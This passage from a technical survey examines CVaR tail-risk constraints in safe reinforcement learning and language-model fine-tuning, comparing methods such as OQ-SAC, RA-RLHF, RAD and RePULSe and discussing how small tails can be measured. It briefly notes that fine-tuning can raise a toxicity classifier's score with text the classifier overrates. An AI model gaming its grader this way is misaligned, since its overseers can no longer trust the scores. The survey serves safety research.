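Results were much better in four locomotion tasks, the simulated runs with a speed limit described earlier. Tetteh and Fleming tested their own method, OQ-SAC, on these and on four navigation tasks. OQ-SAC uses quantile critics and penalises the average of the top four of 16 predicted quantiles, so it trains on the worst quarter of futures, although the test covers the worst tenth of episodes. They chose a fixed multiplier for each task. While collecting data, the agent shifts its actions towards those that might turn out better than the critics' average estimate.

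Each method was trained from several random starting points, or seeds, and counted as safe on a task only if every seed was tail-safe. The table gives averages over seeds for OQ-SAC and for SAC-Lagrangian, which limits average cost.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC tail | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
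| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |
| PointGoal2 | 4.6 | 358 | −0.2 | 475 |
| PointButton1 | 1.2 | 397 | −2.6 | 245 |
| CarButton1 | −0.7 | 468 | −0.3 | 331 |
| PointPush1 | −0.1 | 204 | 0.0 | 76 |

OQ-SAC was safe on every seed in HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. In Walker2d, four of five seeds were safe and the fifth had a tail of 28.3. It was safe in none of the four navigation tasks, and in three of them its tail was worse than SAC-Lagrangian's. The clearest examples of a safe mean with an unsafe tail are in PointPush1, where both methods met the mean budget, with mean costs of 20 and 8.

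The locomotion results don't show that CVaR was responsible for the success. Tetteh and Fleming also tested OQ-SAC with an ordinary mean-cost penalty, the average of all 16 quantiles, and it was still tail-safe on every seed of the two tasks they tried, HalfCheetah and Hopper. Its return on Hopper was also higher, at 1,246. Removing the shifted exploration but keeping the CVaR penalty worked too. They did not remove both at once, and every version kept the hand-picked multiplier, which may explain much of the success.

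Training with a lower mean budget could also make SAC-Lagrangian tail-safe. A budget of 10 was enough on HalfCheetah and a budget of 5 on Hopper, in one run each. Both are looser than the 2.5 that would have guaranteed a tail within 25. Lowering the budget also made PPO-Lagrangian tail-safe on Hopper, but no budget tested did so on HalfCheetah.

### When safe episodes are frequent and rewarding

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that training can keep an agent's worst episodes within budget when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Their HalfCheetah policy stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes, with a median return of 2,931. A Walker2d policy stayed within budget in 99.5% of episodes, and those episodes had a median return of 2,962. Safe episodes earned almost nothing on PointGoal2. Some earned a lot on PointButton1, but only 7% of episodes there were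 safe.

With a budget of 25 and α = 0.1, the tail bound allows at most 1% of episodes to have a cost of 250. A runner can meet this bound by staying below the speed limit, which works in every situation. Tetteh and Fleming think navigation may be harder because the agent must pass through hazardous places to do its task, so penalizing cost also discourages the task.

This explanation nearly restates the result, because a policy with a high return whose worst tenth of episodes averages under 25 must have mostly safe episodes, including some rewarding ones. It is more useful as a diagnosis. If an agent's safe episodes earn no reward, its developers can suspect that a heavier penalty will only make it stop pursuing reward.

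A small experiment varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run per setting. With one, four and eight hazards, the return stayed near 27 while the tail rose from 40.9 to 82.3 and then 176.9. With sixteen, the return fell to 6.8 and the tail reached 397.2. The two-hazard agent had a negative return and did not fit the trend. The agent exceeded its budget even with one hazard, but every run used the same penalty multiplier, so a larger one might have kept that agent within budget.

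Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge several limits in their evidence. Most results rest on three seeds, and each tail estimate on ten episodes, which is few for judging rare outcomes. Each running task had at least one method that controlled the tail, but no navigation task did, so the effect of how costs arise can't be separated from the other differences between the two kinds of task. The agents also received simple sensor readings instead of camera images, and only one cost signal.

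### Positive results elsewhere

Other researchers report more success, but they test different tails against different budgets, and some of them report no tail at all.

| Study | Part of the tail | Budget | What it reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetteh and Fleming, OQ-SAC | worst 10% | 25 | mean and tail | safe on every seed in 3 of 8 tasks |
| McCarthy and colleagues, navigation | worst 50% and 25% | 10 | mean and tail | averages close to budget, some over |
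| McCarthy and colleagues, building energy | worst 5% | 720 | mean and tail | average within budget |
| Keswani and colleagues | CVaR in training; 20% to 100% in an ablation | 25 | mean only | mean within budget in 10 of 10 tasks |
| Tangri and Calliess | 2% chance of exceeding the limit | 150, 100 and 5.5 | probability of exceeding it | below 2% on 87% to 100% of seeds |

The results that fit worst with Tetteh and Fleming's come from McCarthy and colleagues. Their method, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), extends WCSAC to deal with excessive caution. In the maze with the guard, described earlier, WCSAC often took neither route to the goal. When the guard appeared 10% of the time, it learned the safe long route on only three of ten seeds. ORAC collects its training data with actions that look promising where its critics disagree, and found the route on eight. (OQ-SAC adapted its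 exploration from this method.)

On PointGoal1, ORAC kept the average cost of its worst quarter of episodes at 10.0, right at its budget. Its return was 32.8, slightly below SAC-Lagrangian's 35.1. WCSAC's worst quarter had a similar average cost of 10.6. On PointButton1 both went somewhat over budget, with 12.7 for ORAC and 11.4 for WCSAC. These figures are averages over ten seeds, and results varied by several units between seeds, so many individual policies must have been over budget even where the average was not. The results would probably have failed Tetteh and Fleming's rule that every seed must pass.

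Still, none of these results resembles a tail cost of 130 with a return near zero. The worst quarter is a gentler test than the worst tenth, which explains part of the difference. But since costs are non-negative, the worst tenth can't average more than 2.5 times the worst quarter, so ORAC's worst tenth on PointGoal1 averaged at most about 25, or 2.5 times its budget. Tetteh and Fleming's mean-cost agents were at 4.4 times or more. McCarthy and colleagues also trained for five million steps instead of one million, cut episodes to 400 steps and made each simulated step longer. Nobody has changed these things one at a time, so longer training may explain much of the gap, in which case the navigation failures were due more to the training runs than to the tasks.

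Whether WCSAC keeps its worst episodes within budget depends on the version tested. McCarthy and colleagues tested it with its original quantile critic, targeting the worst half of episodes, and measured tails of 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1, against a budget of 10. Estimating CVaR with Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula instead lowered these to 9.0 and 13.0. Tetteh and Fleming's version, which uses a normal distribution, kept the tail within budget on HalfCheetah and Ant, but its return on Ant was −683. On Hopper, its tail averaged 179.8.

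ORAC and WCSAC also met a constraint on the worst 5% of episodes in CityLearn, a simulation in which an agent manages a building's heating and electricity through random power cuts. ORAC's worst 5% came to 702.8, against a budget of 720. This tail was only about 12% above the mean, because each episode adds up small temperature errors over 720 steps. Constraining the severe tails in navigation is harder.

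Keswani and colleagues train on CVaR but report mean cost in their main results. Their method had the lowest mean cost in seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and in the ablation, training on a smaller tail lowered the mean further. These results are encouraging, but with a mean of 16.9, as on PointGoal1, the worst tenth of episodes could average as much as 169. On Hopper, the mean was 12.5 with a spread of 23.4. If that is the spread across their five seeds, at least one seed's average cost was over budget. They also tested a driving simulator with a budget of 0.1, which allows almost no collisions, and no method stayed within that budget.

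Tangri and Calliess's method, Canary, caps the probability of exceeding a cost limit at 2%. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds that probability for any distribution using only the mean and standard deviation. For a 2% cap, the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit. A policy that actually satisfies this condition also satisfies the CVaR constraint at α = 0.02, but in two of the three tasks no seed met it. The typical margins in those tasks were 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations, yet costs exceeded the limit in only 0.2% and 1.1% of episodes on average, because the actual distributions were less extreme than the worst case the inequality allows for. The 2% constraint therefore held on most seeds, but nobody knows how far costs went over the limit in the episodes that did exceed it.

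Canary's safety greatly reduced its return. In the navigation task its return was 4.0, compared with 69.0 for an agent trained without constraints, and for the robot with a limited battery it was 81, compared with 1,321. CVaR-CPO, which limits CVaR directly, met the 2% limit as often as Canary in navigation and had a slightly higher return of 6.4, but on the battery task it met the limit on none of its 30 seeds.

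## What has CVaR fine-tuning of language models achieved?

Researchers who fine-tune language models with CVaR have mostly used it as an objective rather than a constraint, so they report how much the worst scores improved but seldom whether tail risk stayed within a set limit. The worst scores usually improved on small models and for harms such as toxic text. The same network often supplied the training signal and graded the results, which weakens this evidence of safety.

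### Very safe answers can offset harmful ones

The work began with a criticism of Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues published in 2023. Safe RLHF uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, and constrains the language model's mean cost. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) object in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that the scores of good responses can offset those of harmful ones.

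This offsetting can be worse than in the control tasks, where no episode could have a negative cost. A cost model learns from comparisons between responses and can score a very safe response far below zero. If nine responses in ten score −12 and the tenth scores 100, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a budget of zero.

When scores can be negative, designers also can't protect the tail just by shrinking the mean budget to α*d*. If scores can fall to −100, a policy can score 100 on a tenth of its responses and −100 on the rest, and still average −80. Its CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, so a CVaR constraint would rule it out. Designers could instead set every negative score to zero before averaging. Safe responses would then no longer offset harmful ones, and the smaller mean budget would protect the tail.

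### Training on the lowest-scoring responses

Chaudhary and colleagues propose Risk-Averse RLHF (RA-RLHF), which uses a single reward model and no budget. It is designed to raise the average score of the worst α fraction of responses, which here are those with the lowest reward.

Before this stage, the model is fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text, so that it already produces some good responses. In each training iteration, the model writes one response to each of 128 prompts. The reward model scores all the responses, and the algorithm updates the language model using only the lowest-scoring ones, with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

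For the first 30 iterations, the algorithm trains on all 128 responses. It then trains on only the lowest-scoring ones, whose number falls at a constant rate until it reaches α times 128 when training is 95% complete, and stays there. The reduction is gradual because a model trained only on its worst responses from the beginning would see few successes to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues adapted the schedule from work on risk-averse reinforcement learning by Greenberg and colleagues.

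Training on a film-review task used an α of 0.4, so the number of responses used per iteration fell from 128 to 52. A toxic-comment task used an α of 0.2, which reduced the number to 26. Only about the last ten of the 194 film-review iterations used the final number, so most of that training used a larger fraction of responses than the stated α.

### Results on the hardest prompts

In each task, the model continued text that someone else had started. In the film-review task, it had to finish reviews from IMDb in a positive tone. In the toxic-comment task, it received the first few words of comments on Wikipedia discussion pages, taken from the Jigsaw dataset, and had to write a non-toxic continuation. A third task also required non-toxic continuations, but used web text from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. The main model was GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

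The table gives average scores on the worst prompts. Higher scores are better. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, here positive reviews, so lower is better.

| Model | Reviews, sentiment | Jigsaw, non-toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity | Reviews, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −2.61 | 0.35 | 1.66 | 44.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −2.47 | 0.53 | 1.15 | 39.6 |
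| RLHF | −1.16 | 1.69 | 2.56 | 44.3 |
| RA-RLHF | −0.44 | 2.06 | 2.83 | 47.4 |

RA-RLHF had the best score in all three tasks but slightly higher perplexity. In the toxicity tasks, its lead over RLHF was several times the variation between seeds. Its lead on the review task was larger (0.72) but less certain, because the standard deviations over three seeds were 0.37 for RLHF and 0.51 for RA-RLHF.

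Chaudhary and colleagues chose the worst prompts by scoring the prompts alone, then averaged the scores of the model's continuations, so these figures are not the CVaR of the responses. For reviews, the worst prompts were those that scored −2.5 or lower, which includes at least 7% of the test set. The average shows how the model usually handles a hostile prompt, but many good continuations could offset a few appalling ones, which was the original complaint about Safe RLHF.

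For reviews and for Jigsaw, the same classifier served as the reward model in training and graded the results. The results therefore show that RA-RLHF raised the classifier's score, but they don't establish that a person would find the text less toxic, because training can also raise the score by producing text that the classifier overrates. Chaudhary and colleagues checked for crude versions of this problem and found that the text stayed varied and the model didn't simply repeat words such as "great". But in one of their examples, the classifier gave a good score to a review that called the acting fantastic just after calling the film awful and its plot stupid.

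RA-RLHF also beat RLHF on the average over all prompts, for example by 4.58 to 4.29 on RealToxicityPrompts. This is odd because RLHF trains for the average, so it should do at least as well if both methods are trained equally well and are equally free to depart from the reference policy. Some of RA-RLHF's advantage may therefore come from departing further from that policy, which is consistent with its higher perplexity. An RLHF run with a weaker penalty on such departures would help show how much of the gain came from concentrating on the tail.

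Two smaller experiments had similar results. In one, Chaudhary and colleagues repeated the review task once with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. On the worst prompts, it scored −1.11 after RA-RLHF and −1.51 after RLHF, with perplexities of 23.0 and 22.1. Because memory and time were limited, they used batches of eight, a much smaller model as the reference policy, and only 70% of the training data.

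With GPT-2, lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 and then 0.2 raised the average reward on 5,000 test samples from 1.57 to 1.74 and 1.76, while perplexity rose from 46.3 to 47.5 and 48.6. These averages combine easy and hard prompts, so they don't show whether a smaller α helped with the hard ones. The last gain in reward, 0.02, is also far too small to mean much, given how much results differed between seeds.

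### Hard prompts and rare answers

A language model can produce a bad response because it usually handles the prompt badly, or by chance on a prompt it usually handles well. The prompts it handles worst form the prompt tail, and the worst responses to a given prompt form that prompt's response tail. CVaR for language models can be defined to cover both tails or only the response tail.

RA-RLHF ranks responses to different prompts against one another. When it keeps the lowest 40% of a batch of film reviews, most of what it keeps will be continuations of hostile openings. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, who train one model that users can set to different risk levels, nevertheless write RA-RLHF's objective in another way. They take the CVaR of the responses to each prompt separately and then average over prompts. In terms of cost, with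 *x* for the prompt, the two quantities are

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)}_{\text{pooled}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C \mid x)\big]}_{\text{averaged over prompts}}.$$

The average of the per-prompt CVaRs can be very different from the pooled CVaR. Suppose that one prompt in 100 always leads to a cost of 100, and the others always lead to a cost of 0. Each prompt's CVaR then equals its cost, so the average over prompts is 1. The pooled CVaR at α = 0.01 is 100, because the responses to the one bad prompt fill the tail. If instead every prompt leads to a cost of 100 with a probability of 1%, both quantities are 100 at α = 0.01.

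The averaged version is never larger than the pooled CVaR, because Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula uses one threshold ν for all prompts in the pooled CVaR but the best threshold for each prompt in the averaged version. Limiting the pooled CVaR therefore also limits the averaged version, but limiting the averaged version may not reduce the risk on a dangerous prompt. Critics that compute a separate tail for each obstacle layout have the same problem.

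However, pooling can give rare failures on ordinary prompts no weight in training. This happens when hard prompts are common enough to fill the whole tail and the failure scores no worse than a typical response to a hard prompt. Suppose α = 0.1 and a tenth of prompts always lead to a cost of 50. A response with a cost of 40 then has no effect on the pooled CVaR, even if it was a surprising failure on a harmless question. A catastrophic response should have a cost above 50 and so displace one of the others in the tail, but for that to happen, the model must produce it during training and the scorer must rate it as worse.

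### Failures that training rarely samples

The film-review training used about 25,000 responses. A response with a probability of one in a million most likely never appeared among them, and selecting the worst responses in a batch does nothing about responses missing from that batch. A model that answers a billion queries would give a response this rare about a thousand times.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it. As bad responses become rarer during training, they receive fewer corrections, and any further decline has to come indirectly, from changes to similar responses or from good responses becoming more likely. CVaR methods try to concentrate on the bad responses,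 but Zhao and colleagues say they typically need too many samples.

Their alternative, RePULSe, trains a second language model to find bad responses. The second model aims to draw a response *y* to a prompt *x* with probability proportional to

$$p(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(y)},$$

where *p* is the main model's current probability of giving that response, *r* is its reward, and β controls how strongly the search favours low rewards. The factor *p* keeps the search on responses that the main model might actually give. Training then lowers the main model's probability of the responses found in this way, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on its own responses, which keeps the average reward high. (This is not a CVaR objective, since nothing in it refers to a fixed fraction of outcomes.)

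In a small demonstration, Zhao and colleagues had DistilGPT2 continue a single prompt, "This man is a", with at most two tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The training reward came from a toxicity classifier, but they measured success with a hand-made list of mostly swear words. Because the output was so short, they could calculate the exact probability of a listed word instead of sampling outputs until one appeared.

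Ordinary reinforcement learning cut this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level, at almost the same average reward. It did so with only half as many updates to the main model as the other methods, because the second model's samples were counted against it. The experiment avoids both weaknesses of the RA-RLHF evaluation, since it measures the rare outcome directly and doesn't grade the model with the training reward, but its two-word outputs are a long way from real use.

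### Quantile targets and token-by-token risk

*Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents Quantile-Guided Alignment, a method that lets users choose which part of the reward distribution to improve. A user could require, for example, that 95% of responses score at least 2. The method enforces such targets by adding to the reward, and users can set several at once, on one kind of reward or on several. These targets fit fairly naturally into ordinary RLHF because the share of responses that meet a threshold is the average of a yes-or-no score. Wang and colleagues report that, in tests on conversation and code generation, the method significantly improved quality in the targeted tails while maintaining overall performance.

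A single target at the 95% quantile is a chance constraint, so the remaining 5% of responses could be mildly unhelpful or disastrous. Adding targets at 99% and 99.9% leaves fewer responses unconstrained, but nothing controls those beyond the most extreme target.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, apply a risk measure at every token, whereas ordinary CVaR is calculated from the costs of finished responses. Their method, Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment (RSA), uses a nested risk measure, which is calculated backwards from the end of the response. One token before the end, the value of the text is the CVaR (or another risk measure) of the costs that the last token could lead to. One token earlier, it is the CVaR of those values, and so on back to the prompt.

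Nesting usually makes the measure stricter. Suppose a response consists of two tokens, each of which independently goes wrong 10% of the time, and the response has a loss of 100 only if both go wrong. Then 1% of responses have a loss of 100, and ordinary CVaR at α = 0.1 is 10. Nested CVaR works backwards from the second token. If the first token has gone wrong, the worst tenth of continuations all have a loss of 100, so the value at that point is 100. Otherwise it is 0. The first token goes wrong a tenth of the time, so the worst tenth of these values are all 100, and the nested CVaR of the whole response is 100. Over hundreds of tokens, nested CVaR can come close to the loss of the worst possible response.

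Zhang and colleagues chose nested measures for tractability, because a nested measure can assign a value to each partial response in turn, without the extra record of past costs that ordinary CVaR requires. That requirement is less of an obstacle for language models than for robots, since a language model's input includes the prompt and everything written so far. But nested CVaR is hard to interpret, because it is not the average over any fixed fraction of complete responses. It is sometimes slightly lower than ordinary CVaR at the same α. A limit on nested CVaR therefore does not give the bounds on catastrophic responses that ordinary CVaR gives.

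RSA first aligns the model for helpfulness and then derives a safer policy from it, whereas Safe RLHF trains the policy and a multiplier together. Zhang and colleagues report high helpfulness, strong safety on a range of harmful prompts, and a significant reduction in rare, high-impact unsafe responses. They also want to keep the model from drifting so far from the reference policy that its reasoning gets worse. *Risk-Aware Direct Preference Optimization Under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, 2025) had already used nested risk for that purpose, in training on human preferences without a safety constraint.

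### Constraining the whole cost distribution

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to putting a CVaR constraint on a language model. Its method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), keeps the reward and cost models of Safe RLHF but replaces the limit on average cost with a quantile-by-quantile comparison between the costs of the model in training and those of the reference policy. If the trained model's cost is no higher at any quantile, its responses are safer in the strong sense of first-order stochastic dominance.

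Few pairs of policies satisfy this exactly, so RAD asks for a minimum amount of improvement, κ:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\!\big(F_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1}(q)-F_{\pi}^{-1}(q),\ 0\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

The first quantile function is the reference policy's and the second is the trained model's. The weights *w* set how much each quantile counts. Equal weights give the mean, while putting all the weight on the top tenth gives CVaR at α = 0.1. RAD estimates the quantiles from responses to many prompts together, so its CVaR is the pooled one.

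Satisfying this constraint does not guarantee a lower CVaR, because the formula sums only the improvements. For example, with κ = 10 and the CVaR weights, training could lower costs by 12 across nine tenths of the tail but raise them by 500 in the remaining tenth, the worst 1% of all responses. The improvements contribute 10.8, so the constraint holds, but CVaR rises by 39.2. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and prove that CVaR falls by at least κ if no quantile in the tail gets worse. They also say that such deteriorations typically shrink towards zero as training converges. Even then, the guarantee is relative to the reference policy, which may itself have very high costs in the tail.

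Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, was trained using human judgements from the BeaverTails dataset. The table shows four of the seven choices of weights. The middle column gives the share of responses to test prompts that the cost model judged safe. The last column gives results on HarmBench, a collection of prompts written to provoke harmful responses. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged which of two responses was less harmful.

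| Method | Judged safe, BeaverTails | Win / tie / loss against Safe RLHF, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 55% | 12% / 20% / 68% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, weight near one quantile (VaR) | 88% | 40% / 29% / 32% |
| RAD, weight on the worst tenth (CVaR) | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, weights rising towards the worst (power) | 96% | 30% / 49% / 21% |

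The CVaR version cut the share of unsafe responses from 7% to 3%. Chittepu and colleagues write that RAD models consistently produce more safe responses than the baselines, but the equal-weight and VaR versions produced fewer than Safe RLHF, and the results of both versions varied considerably between seeds. Putting weight on the whole upper tail seems to help, since comparing distributions with equal weights gave no gain.

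Another result supports the complaint about averages. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version of RAD had a lower cost in the worst tenth of responses but a higher average cost. Its other responses must therefore have scored worse than Safe RLHF's, even though more of its responses were safe. Safe RLHF had evidently lowered its average partly by making safe responses even safer. A CVaR method should produce this trade-off between the tail and the average. RA-RLHF improved both, which leaves open whether it was simply better trained. The RAD model was also somewhat less helpful, according to the reward model. Chittepu and colleagues did not test whether Safe RLHF would have done as well if the negative scores of safe responses had been set to zero.

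The cost model used in training again judged the BeaverTails responses. On HarmBench, where the judge was independent, the CVaR version's lead over Safe RLHF shrank to about four percentage points, less than the variation between seeds. The power version had a clearer lead of ten points. However, the judge only picked the less harmful response in each comparison, so a narrow win counted as much as avoiding a very dangerous response.

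In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) start from the disagreement between machine and human scorers. They calibrate a model without needing access to its weights, and prove that the procedure controls a chosen tail measure with high confidence. The measure can be CVaR or any other weighted average of quantiles. The method is meant to give the assurance expected of a constraint, but it doesn't rely on fine-tuning.

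### Larger models, agents and commercial use

Some methods use the language of risk for a different problem. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) penalises variance across the rewards that a single response receives, so that a correct answer can't make up for being unsafe or badly formatted. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with RVPO scored 0.254 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, against 0.207 for a competing method. RVPO does not single out rare responses, so a model that does well on every reward in 999 of 1,000 responses would receive almost no penalty for the remaining one.

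Researchers have tested CVaR itself on smaller models. Among the CVaR experiments with published model sizes, Liu and colleagues used the largest model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. None of these studies reports a test on an agent that carries out long tasks with real tools. The closest are RVPO's tool-calling tests, which used rule-based checks and models of up to 3 billion parameters. No major developer appears to have said publicly that it trains its models with a CVaR constraint, but this is only weak evidence that none does, because developers disclose little about their training.

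### Toxic text and catastrophic failures

The harms in these experiments are much more frequent than catastrophes, and each does much less damage. RA-RLHF used α of 0.4 and 0.2, and RAD's CVaR version used 0.1. These are reasonable choices for toxic comments, because a model may produce many of them, each does limited harm, and improving the worst fifth of responses removes a good part of the total harm. After RAD training, however, only 3% of responses were unsafe according to the cost model, so about 70% of the responses in the worst tenth were already safe.

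Chaudhary and colleagues' scores would barely have changed if fine-tuning had removed or introduced a rare catastrophic response. If non-toxicity scores span ten points, and one response in 10,000 gets the lowest possible score instead of the highest, that response makes up 0.05% of the tail at α = 0.2 and lowers the tail's average by at most 0.005 points. The standard deviation between seeds in the Jigsaw experiment was more than ten times as large.

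None of these experiments measured whether reducing toxicity also makes rarer and more serious failures less likely, such as a coding agent deleting a company's records. It might if both kinds of failure have the same causes, but a model that insults people when provoked may have little in common with an agent that deletes records.

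## How should the risk level be chosen, and can so small a tail be measured?

A smaller α would give rare catastrophes more weight than they had in the fine-tuning experiments. But designers would then have to decide how small to make α and estimate an average over outcomes that may never have occurred in testing.

### The risk level can reverse a safety ranking

Policy A has a loss of 100 in 1% of episodes, and policy B has a loss of 15 in 10% of episodes. Their losses are otherwise zero. At α = 0.1, A has a CVaR of 10 and B has a CVaR of 15, so A looks safer. At α = 0.01, A's CVaR is 100 and B's is still 15, so B looks much safer. The ranking flips at α = 1/15, or about 0.067.

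Both rankings are defensible. Over 100 episodes, A causes on average one outcome with a cost of 100, while B causes ten with a cost of 15 each, for a total of 150. If harms simply add up, A is better, as its lower mean cost indicates. B is better if one severe outcome is worse than ten mild ones, which is plausible when the severe outcome is a death and the mild ones are dented bumpers. But costs of 100 and 15 imply that the ten mild outcomes are worse, so designers who choose α = 0.01 are partly overriding the costs they assigned. They could also express their preference directly by raising the cost of the severe outcome. At 200, A would have the higher mean cost too.

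### Working backwards from a tolerable failure rate

For an all-or-nothing catastrophe with cost *K* and probability *p*, the CVaR constraint holds exactly when *pK* ≤ α*d*. Designers who can name the highest probability they would accept, *p*\*, can therefore solve for the risk level:

$$\alpha = \frac{p^* K}{d}.$$

With *K* = 1000, a budget of 25 and a tolerable probability of one in a million, α is 0.00004, which corresponds to the worst one in 25,000 episodes. This α is 2,500 times smaller than the 0.1 used in most of the experiments.

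The formula still leaves designers with the difficulty of choosing *K* and *p*\*, which are judgements about harm that can't be derived from statistics. It also gives a different α for each kind of failure. Suppose the same system can cause an injury with a cost of 100, which the designers would tolerate once in 1,000 episodes. The formula then gives an α of 0.004. Using the smaller α for both kinds of failure would limit injuries to one in 100,000 episodes, a hundred times stricter than intended, and might rule out every useful policy. Two constraints with different risk levels would fit better.

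### Letting users set the risk level

Liu and colleagues train a language model that takes the risk level α as an input along with the prompt, so it can be chosen after training. They add five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, and a small network converts the requested α into a weight for each set. These additions increase the number of parameters by about 1%. They train the model at α values of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and test it at the levels in between.

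For comparison, they used RA-RLHF to train separate models at fixed risk levels. The table gives the average scores for the worst 20% and worst 80% of each model's responses on two tasks. Scores measure harmlessness on the Safe-RLHF task and positive sentiment in film reviews on the IMDB task, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.2 | Safe-RLHF, α = 0.8 | IMDB, α = 0.2 | IMDB, α = 0.8 |
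|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One model, given α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The choice of training level made a large difference on the Safe-RLHF task at α = 0.2, where standard deviations over five seeds were only about 0.2. The model trained at 0.1 also performed best at α = 0.8, which is odd because training on the worst 90% of responses targets the worst 80% more directly than training on the worst 10% does. RA-RLHF's lead over ordinary RLHF on average scores was similarly odd. In both cases, the models may differ in more than their risk level.

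The IMDB scores reverse the order at α = 0.8, which would be a real case of caution making a model perform worse. However, the gap is 0.10 and the standard deviations are about 0.25. The reported average of 0.89 over the worst 80% of responses is also hard to reconcile with another published figure for the same model, an average of 0.69 over the worst 60%. The scores are probabilities, so even if the other 40% of responses all scored 1, the average over all responses would be about 0.81, and the worst 80% can't average more than that.

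These figures come from Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model. Liu and colleagues also tested a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The scoring models had also guided the training, so Liu and colleagues asked a separate language model, Gemma 4 31B, to rate the small model's responses for safety from 0 to 10. The adjustable model did about as well as models trained separately for each tested α, which won between 49% and 56% of comparisons against it. This supports the claim that one model can replace several, but it doesn't test the effect of α itself, because the judge never compared the model trained at α = 0.1 with the one trained at α = 0.9.

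Even when α is adjustable, someone has to choose its value. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no field using CVaR appears to have a generally accepted procedure for this. People take α from regulations or try several values and compare the results. Energy researchers, for instance, often try values from 0.1 down to 0.01. One could also infer α from the choices people make under risk, but everyday choices may be a poor guide to acceptable rates of catastrophe. Liu and colleagues also warn that a user could raise α to make the model less cautious, and they recommend that developers in high-stakes fields allow only values within a tested range.

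### How many episodes a small tail needs

Out of *n* test episodes, an average of α*n* belong to the tail. Tetteh and Fleming's test of 100 episodes has ten. At α = 0.001, 100 episodes would contain an average of 0.1 tail episodes, and about 90% of tests would contain none. When a test contains none, the computed CVaR is the highest cost in the sample, which is no higher than the true VaR.

Even at α = 0.1, a rare catastrophe makes the estimate erratic. The earlier policy, which costs 1,000 in one episode out of 400 and nothing otherwise, has a CVaR of 25. Estimates from tests of 100 episodes are right on average, but 78% of such tests contain no catastrophe and give a CVaR of 0, while the rest give 100 or more.

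How long would a test have to be to rule out a given failure rate? If failures are independent and have probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers who want 95% confidence need this chance to be at most 5%, which gives

$$n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 20}{-\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}.$$

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. To be equally confident that the chance of any catastrophe in *N* deployed episodes is below 1%, designers must show that the failure rate per episode is below about 0.01/*N*. Even if no failures occur, that requires a test about 300 times as long as the deployment.

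A large developer can afford to test three million short answers, but not three million surgical operations or week-long software projects. Somebody also has to judge the results. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 300 false alarms in three million answers, and people would have to check each one.

Choosing a different α doesn't avoid this testing requirement. Testers need about 3*K*/(α*d*) failure-free trials to confirm that *pK* ≤ α*d*. If they set α from a tolerable probability *p*\*, this number is again 3/*p*\*.

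### No upper limit without a cap on cost

The problem is worse when costs vary, because no number of test episodes can give an upper limit on CVaR without some assumption about unobserved costs. If we add a catastrophe with probability 1/(100*n*) to any cost distribution, a test of *n* episodes will miss it 99% of the time. But its cost could be a thousand or a trillion, and CVaR grows in proportion to that cost.

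A known maximum cost, *M*, solves this. Let *v* be the highest cost in *n* independent test episodes. By the reasoning above, testers can be 95% confident that at most about 3/*n* of all episodes cost more than *v*, and none of those exceeds *v* by more than *M* − *v*. Putting *v* into Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula as the threshold gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\ \le\ v+\frac{3}{\alpha n}\,(M-v).$$

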